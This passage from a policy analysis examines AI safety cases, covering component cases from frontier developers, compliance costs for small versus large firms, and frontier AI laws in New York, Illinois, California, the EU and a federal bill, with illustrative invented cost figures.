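Barrett and colleagues think developers of frontier AI should supply component safety cases too, because their models end up inside other companies' products. They want developers to describe the conditions of use and also the ways the model can fail or be attacked, so that customers don't have to find these out themselves. They also ask for capability results for a specific version of the model, so that a customer can tell when its own safety case is out of date.

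Barrett and colleagues reached this view after trying to use one developer's published safety case on behalf of an imaginary customer. The safety case was of limited use because it covered only the developer's internal use of the model. It also aimed to rule out severe harm, which they took to mean losses of more than $1 billion, but many customers would find far smaller losses unacceptable. Some objections to the argument were still unresolved. This was a single trial, but the first two problems would affect any safety case that a developer writes mainly for its own decisions.

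As an invented example, suppose 20 customers each need 60 person-days to argue that the same model is safe enough for their products, or 1,200 in total. If the developer spends 100 days on a component case, and each customer then needs only 15 to check its conditions and add its own evidence, the total falls to 400. The customers save 900 days between them, but the developer does 100 days of extra work. It has little reason to write the case unless customers will pay more for a model that comes with one, or a law requires it.

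A component case would be most useful if it rested on an inability argument that held wherever the customer used the model, but such arguments fail once a model is capable enough. A developer could instead argue that its model behaves well in any setting because its aims are sound, though Barrett and colleagues know of no safety case that does this. Customers using the strongest models should therefore expect to have to meet and document a long list of conditions.

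### Confidentiality, liability and unknown uses

A useful component case, like a European model report, may describe how to get past a model's safeguards, so the developer can't share it freely. Samwald and colleagues encourage agreements that let developers and the companies building on their models share information about risks while protecting sensitive details. The developer might publish the conditions of use and give the full failure analysis only to customers who sign such an agreement. That could work for a few hundred large customers, but not for everyone with an online account. Other customers would have to rely on an independent assessor's summary, as UL 4600 allows for self-driving cars, but the summary might leave out details they need.

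Even if developers solved the problem of secrecy, liability could discourage them from providing a component case, since it could help a plaintiff, as other safety records can. A cautious developer might set conditions that hardly any customer could meet, such as having an expert check every answer. The document would then protect the developer without helping the customer. But clear conditions can also protect a developer fairly, since they make it easier to show that an accident happened because a customer ignored them. A customer could reasonably ask the developer to name at least one realistic product that meets all the conditions.

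Unknown uses are probably the hardest obstacle. The sensor's supplier knows that its product will go into a car, but a language model might write advertisements for one customer and control machinery for another. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody can assess a model's safety properties separately from the system around it, because prompts, tools and users' working practices all affect its behaviour. Taken strictly, this would rule out any component case that simply called a model safe. Barrett and colleagues largely agree, since they regard safety as a property of the whole system. They want developers only to supply material that fits into a customer's argument. For example, a developer could report how often its model invents a dosage when it reads prescriptions, and leave the hospital to show that a pharmacist would catch the error.

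Even industries with long experience of component safety cases find this difficult. In the survey by de la Vara and colleagues, 61% of those who answered had trouble, in at least some of their projects, assessing how a reused component would affect the whole system, and only 10% had never had this problem. Most of those components were much easier to specify than a language model.

A customer's case also needs upkeep whenever the developer changes the model. Lee and colleagues point out that such changes may happen without notice and outside the product owner's control. If each of the 20 customers needs five person-days to check its case against a new version, four versions a year would take them 400 person-days in total, as much work as the original shared case and all the customers' additions combined. A developer could cut this to 100 by keeping each version available for a year, so that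 customers had to move only once a year. However, if someone found a serious jailbreak in the old version, customers would have to move early or go on using a model whose safety case no longer held.

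## Whether small developers are disadvantaged

The work of writing a safety case depends mostly on the system, so a company with 30 employees may need almost as many person-days as a company with 3,000. But small AI companies differ in what they have to document. A few train frontier models, others adapt or release open models, whose weights anyone can download, and many more build products on another company's model.

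### Which small companies face the duty

Companies that train frontier models have the most direct duties, although none of the main AI laws mentions safety cases. California, New York and Illinois apply their frontier laws to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and add heavier duties for large developers. Europe's safety and security report has a lower threshold, so it applies to some companies that the state laws do not cover.

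Whether small companies that adapt open models are disadvantaged can depend on the wording of a legal definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few rented chips should fall outside it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, and counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so someone could argue that a company that spends $5,000 fine-tuning a frontier model has trained one. The legislators probably didn't intend that, but a small company in Illinois might want a lawyer's opinion before assuming it is exempt.

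Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The EU AI Act also exempts providers of open models from some of the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Companies that build products on someone else's model are mostly outside the frontier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, licenses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer in New York. Buhl and colleagues also exclude these companies from their proposal. Such companies may still have to write a safety case because of what they sell. A start-up that sells software to hospitals may need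 one, while one that uses the same model to write advertisements probably doesn't.

### The same document in two companies

Suppose firm A has 30 employees and firm B has 3,000, and each employee works 220 days a year. Firm A then has 6,600 person-days a year and firm B has 660,000. Firm A writes one safety case a year and firm B writes six. Under the invented figures used so far, set-up takes 120 person-days and each case takes another 150. A template saves 36 person-days per case.

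| | Firm A | Firm B | A's share of staff time divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No template | 270 days (4.1%) | 1,020 days (0.15%) | 26 |
| Each builds its own template, for 60 days | 294 days (4.5%) | 864 days (0.13%) | 34 |
| Both adapt a shared template, for 10 days | 244 days (3.7%) | 814 days (0.12%) | 30 |
| Shared template, and guidance that halves set-up | 184 days (2.8%) | 754 days (0.11%) | 24 |

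If each firm builds its own template, firm A is worse off, because using the template for one case saves less than the 60 days it takes to build. Firm B uses its template six times and saves 156 days after subtracting the time spent building it.

The shared template cuts firm A's cost by 10% and firm B's by 20%, so it helps both firms but widens the relative gap between them. Firm A should still want it, because a company deciding whether it can afford a safety case cares about the 26 days it saves, not about its competitor's savings. The relative gap matters more when the two firms compete on price, but even then the effect is small if documentation is a small part of their spending.

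Guidance that halves set-up work is the only measure in the table that narrows the relative gap. It saves each firm 60 days, which is 22% of firm A's original total and 6% of firm B's. Free training, examples of accepted cases and answers to questions before submission could all reduce set-up work. A longer template probably wouldn't, since staff would have more to learn.

Even if set-up took no staff time, firm A would spend 150 days and firm B 900. Firm A's share of staff time would still be about 17 times as large, because firm B has 100 times the staff but only six times as many cases. The gap would narrow further only if firm A's cases were shorter than firm B's. They might be in practice, because a large company's most capable models need arguments about safeguards, and a small company's model may need only an inability argument.

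The table also leaves out some disadvantages of being small. Firm A's 270 days are more than one full-time job, and the person with the right knowledge is probably also the person who trains the model. If a reviewer takes two weeks, firm A may have nothing else to release in the meantime, whereas firm B has five other models. But communication is easier at firm A, where the writer can ask the engineer at the next desk why the team chose a test. Firm B's writer may have to find out which department made the decision.

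### Estimates for the EU AI Act

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, is one of the few attempts to compare compliance costs with the cost of building a model. EU institutions were still negotiating the Act at the time. The analysis used the European Parliament's draft Article 28b because it was the strictest version under discussion, so the figures do not describe the final law.

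| Training computation | Total investment | All compliance costs | Documentation and quality management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | 1.34% | 0.59% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | 0.42% | 0.15% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €457 million | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | 0.07% | 0.02% |

The estimate for the smallest model has three parts. Internal evaluations cost about €362,500, which pays five extra employees San Francisco salaries for three months. Outside evaluators cost about €101,000, assuming the model fails its first evaluation and needs a second. Technical documentation and a quality management system (the company's procedures for checking and recording its own work) cost €360,000, whatever the size of the model.

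This estimate assumes that documentation costs the same for every model, so its share of the investment is about 33 times as large for the smallest model as for the largest. The two invented firms showed a similar pattern. But even for the smallest model the share is only 0.59%, and The Future Society concludes that the costs are negligible and wouldn't hinder innovation.

That conclusion depends on what counts as investment. The Future Society assumes that developers buy their chips, and it adds €41 million of labour to every model, which is half of OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022. For a small company that rented its chips, employed 30 people and spent €10 million in total, the same compliance work would come to about 8% of spending. The memo also argues for stricter rules, which gave The Future Society a reason to find low costs, although several of its assumptions, such as the salaries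 and the failed evaluation, raise the estimate.

Critics of the AI Act have often cited much higher figures for companies that make products, saying the Act would add 17% to the cost of an AI system or cost a small company €400,000. Both figures go back to a 2021 study that the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies prepared for the Commission's impact assessment. The study covered high-risk AI systems, not frontier models.

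The study took an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimated €29,277 for meeting five sets of requirements, which is 17%:

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |

Documentation and record-keeping make up 15% of the total compliance cost, or 2.6% of the cost of the system. About three-quarters of the rest goes on human oversight and on accuracy and robustness. The total, 17% of the cost of the system, assumes a company that did none of this work before the law required it. A company that already tests its product for accuracy would not pay for that part again, so 17% is closer to a maximum than to an average. The estimate covers only high-risk systems.

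The €400,000 estimate comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, and is for a company with a turnover of €10 million. It appears to combine the study's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, about €330,000, with about €71,000 for a year's maintenance. A maker of medical devices would normally have such a system already. For a company of this size without one, the cost would be a serious expense at 4% of turnover, with more than four-fifths of it going to set-up.

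The Future Society also takes its €330,000 figure for quality management from the Commission's impact assessment. It puts technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000, and the upper end is close to the study's total for all five requirements. If the range comes from that total, the memo overstates the cost of the documents themselves, and a lower figure would strengthen its conclusion.

### Firm size in other fields

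The smaller offshore oil companies complained about paperwork more than the large ones, but complaints don't show how costs vary with size. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2022), the economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang used data on occupations to estimate that American employers spent an average of 1.34% of their wage bill on complying with regulation between 2002 and 2014. The share rose with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then fell.

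One likely reason is that many rules exempt the smallest employers. Another is that the method counts employees' wages, but small companies often pay outside lawyers or consultants instead, so their true burden could be higher than it looks. The result still suggests that the burden may be heaviest for a growing company that has outgrown the exemptions but doesn't yet have a large company's economies of scale.

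Customers can add to the disadvantage, as an example from European privacy law shows. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), tracked websites' use of outside technology suppliers when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Websites cut their use of these suppliers by about 15% and were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became about 17% more concentrated. The overall changes had faded by the end of the year, but they lasted longer in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The law did not require websites to prefer large suppliers, but they may have thought Google was a safer choice than a company they knew little about.

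English health software is a closer comparison, because small suppliers write safety cases. Under DCB0129, an NHS standard for the makers of health software, a supplier appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The supplier then writes a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The NHS publishes templates for these documents. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or surgery to assess the software in its own setting, so the supplier's report works much like a component safety case.

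A start-up with five employees can meet the standard without employing a full-time specialist, because consultancies hire out clinical safety officers. The same arrangement could help firm A. Suppose a consultant who already has the training and tools does the 90 days of structuring and charges one and a half times what an employee costs. Firm A still keeps its records, answers the reviewers and spends 20 days briefing the consultant. The total cost equals 135 + 40 + 20 + 20 = 215 days of its staff's time, compared with 270 without the consultant. Hiring the consultant remains cheaper until the price reaches about twice the cost of an employee. But the Nimrod case shows what can go wrong when a contractor writes the document, so firm A would have to make sure that its own managers could explain the argument.

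The NHS example shows that small companies can produce safety cases when someone else supplies the forms and the specialists. It is weaker evidence that the burden is light, because companies that gave up on selling to the NHS don't appear among its suppliers. Health software also has familiar hazards that a template can list in advance, such as showing a doctor the wrong patient's record. The hazards of a general-purpose model are much harder to list in advance.

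### Relief in American law

California, New York and Illinois all use $500 million in annual revenue to separate large frontier developers from smaller ones. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill, would separate them differently.

| | Who counts as large | What smaller frontier developers must do | Main extra duties for large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments |
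| New York | The same | The same | The same as California, plus a share of the supervising office's costs |
| Illinois | The same | The same | The same as California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Transparency report that includes risk assessments, incident reports | Safety framework, yearly independent audit, registration |

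In New York and Illinois, the smaller developer's report has seven basic items, such as the release date and the intended uses. A company could write this in a day or two, and may put it in a system card it already planned to publish. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is more demanding, because somebody has to recognise an incident and be available when it happens.

New York also limits its civil penalties to large developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the state cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

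Audits are the biggest difference between the states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. In Illinois, a developer that crosses the revenue threshold after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. If preparing took 270 person-days, as in the invented first safety case, the developer would need about four people working full-time for those 90 days. A company with $500 million in revenue can staff that, and at $1,000 a day the work would cost about 0.05% of its revenue, so the threshold is well above the size at which the paperwork would be a burden.

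The choice of measure can matter more than the amount. New York's law originally counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, according to JD Supra, and did not consider revenue. Consider three invented companies, each of which has trained a frontier model:

| Company | New York's original law | The three states now | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
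|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion of AI spending in three years, no revenue | Large | Smaller | Smaller |
| $1.2 billion of AI spending, $60 million of revenue over three years | Large | Smaller | Large |
| $1.2 billion of AI spending, $600 million of revenue each year | Large | Large | Large |

The company with no revenue could have hundreds of highly paid researchers and one of the most capable models in the world. Its investors have clearly given it enough money to write a safety framework, so calling it small doesn't serve the aim of sparing companies that can't pay. The three states and the bill do count the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), so a large company can't avoid the requirements by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

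The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a further tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these developers would have to let a licensed outside organisation continuously assess their safety work. Only a few companies would face this review, the most expensive form. But the bill would also require more of small developers than state laws do, since even the smallest would have to publish some information about their risk assessments.

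The bill is not law, and its final form is uncertain. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Representative Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let more protective state laws survive. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would be premature for a small company to plan around the thresholds until the new wording is public.

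### Simplified forms in Europe

The EU gives small companies exemptions, and its AI Act also lets small and medium-sized companies that make high-risk AI systems present their technical documentation in a simplified way. The Commission must provide a simplified form for the smallest of these companies, and the bodies that assess products must accept it. Without the acceptance requirement, assessors could still ask for the full form, and companies would save no work.

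The Commission's proposal for the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, would extend this relief to "small mid-caps", companies slightly above the usual size limit. Trebbi and Zhang's result suggests that such companies may need it. Companies in that range can check the final text, which may differ from the proposal.

Help that only small companies receive does more to even out the burden than help for everyone. Suppose a simplified form saved firm A half of its 90 days of structuring, and firm B couldn't use it. Firm A's work would fall from 270 days to 225 while firm B's stayed at 1,020, so firm A's share of staff time would be 22 times firm B's instead of 26 times. This would narrow the relative gap more than the shared template and guidance together, although those would help firm A more by reducing its work to 184 days.

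A simplified form can leave out questions that a small company needs to consider. It is easier to justify for a well-understood product, because the assessor already knows the missing details.

### Do the rules protect large companies?

Critics of AI safety rules often argue that large companies welcome the rules because they keep out competitors, and there is some good evidence for this. The cost of a safety case is largely fixed, and the leading companies have already paid part of it. In the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate records that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. A law that requires every developer to have a framework therefore adds little to those companies' costs, while a newcomer has to pay for one from scratch.

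Safety cases may disadvantage small developers more than fixed rules would. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules give developers more legal certainty, and that regulators who rely on safety cases may depend more on industry for information. A large company can employ lawyers and former regulators, and can ask the regulator what it expects. If the company submits the first few cases and the regulator accepts them, reviewers could come to expect 500 pages from everyone. A small company might be better off with a rule that it must run a certain test and stay below a certain score, even if the rule suited its model less well.

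The usual reply is that the duties apply only to companies that can afford them. Buhl and colleagues list this as one of the conditions that make safety cases preferable to specific rules. They think it is likely to hold for frontier AI, because training takes so much money, energy and expertise that only a handful of companies do it. According to The Future Society's figures, a developer that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations invests about €2 billion and spends €360,000 on documentation and quality management. That expense is too small to deter a company that can raise €2 billion. Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, likewise says that the FRONTIER Act concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models.

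For companies that train frontier models today, the reply is more convincing than the criticism that paperwork disadvantages small developers. Computation is a much bigger barrier than paperwork, and the revenue thresholds exempt most companies that would struggle with it. Large companies may also have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule.

The balance could change as training gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, the cost of hardware and energy for a model of 10²⁶ operations would fall from about €1.95 billion to less than €500 million in four years, and many more companies would exceed the threshold. Buhl and colleagues are unsure whether the number of frontier developers will stay so low. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years. The Illinois and New York thresholds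 are set in statute, so the legislatures would have to change them.

Differences between state laws may also burden small companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, expects inconsistent rules to be particularly expensive for smaller businesses and thinks some may withdraw from the most difficult states. His examples included conflicting laws on age verification. The argument is weaker for frontier models for now, because New York and Illinois require the same seven items from smaller developers. It would become stronger if several more states passed frontier laws with their own definitions and forms.

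### Whether exemption is safe

A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, since the harm depends on what the model can do and who can use it. Exempting small companies is therefore safest when their models are clearly weaker than those large companies have already documented.

Open models may not stay weaker for long. Estimates of their lag behind the best closed models vary with the method, but four months is a reasonable working figure. OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If the four-month lag held for hacking, an open model would reach the same level around the beginning of 2027. It might take longer, because the lag is an average over many skills and hacking may be harder to copy than others. The publisher could not then repair the safeguards on copies that people had already downloaded.

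Meta and Alibaba release open models, but the revenue threshold would not exempt them because their revenue is far above $500 million. It would exempt a well-funded start-up that published such a model. The start-up's only duties to New York would be the seven items, prompt incident reports and honest statements about catastrophic risk.

A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations would not be covered, however capable it was. A company can often give a small model much of a larger one's ability by training it on the larger model's output, which is called distillation. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to JD Supra, but the amended definition of a frontier model mentions only the amount of computation. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. Officials reviewing its thresholds would have to consider more efficient training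 methods, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold, but they could only raise it.

A better rule might require a full safety case only from developers whose models show dangerous capabilities. Suppose every small developer ran a standard set of tests for these capabilities, which took 15 person-days with free tools, and one in ten had a model that crossed a red line and so had to write a full case. Developers would then spend an average of 15 + 27 = 42 days, or 0.6% of firm A's staff time. Those who had to write the full case would still spend 270 days each on it, but their models would give other people a reason to want one. A government could use some of the savings to help these developers. The tests would have to be good, since a developer could pass by making little effort to bring out its model's abilities.

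Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases from the leading developers could also help regulators write rules and standards for systems behind the frontier. Large companies would pay to find out which arguments and safeguards work, and small ones could then follow a shorter rule. With a lag of four months, the regulator would have to read the cases, draft the rule and publish it in that time, much faster than most regulators work. For open models, the regulator might also find nothing useful to copy, because many of the large companies' safeguards depend on controlling access to the model.

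### What customers ask for

Even when a developer is exempt from the law, customers such as banks and hospitals may want to see how it tested its AI software. Buhl and colleagues note that companies in aerospace and self-driving cars already use safety cases both to make their own decisions and to build trust with customers. It is unclear how many AI customers ask for more than a system card or a security questionnaire.

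Small suppliers have the most to lose from poor answers, because customers can't rely on the company's reputation instead. The websites that dropped small suppliers after the privacy law took effect may have reasoned this way. A clear safety case could give an unknown company an advantage over other unknown companies that lack one.

Suppose 20 customers each send firm A their own questionnaire every year, and each takes three person-days to answer. Firm A spends 60 days a year on them without producing an argument that its product is safe. If all 20 accepted one safety case and needed only half a day each for further questions, firm A would save 50 days a year. With the shared template and better guidance, the case takes 184 days to produce, so firm A would recover that time in a little under four years if the case needed no updates. A safety case for an AI product would almost certainly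 need updates, and quarterly ones could easily take more than the 50 days saved. Firm A would need more customers or fewer product versions before a safety case took less time than the questionnaires.

Exempting a small model developer can also move the work to companies that are even smaller. In the earlier invented example, a developer's 100-day component case saved 20 customers 45 days each. If the developer is exempt and doesn't write the case, it saves 100 days, but its customers together spend another 900. Some of those customers may be start-ups with five employees, and if they sell to hospitals, they have to write a safety case even if the developer gives them no material for it.
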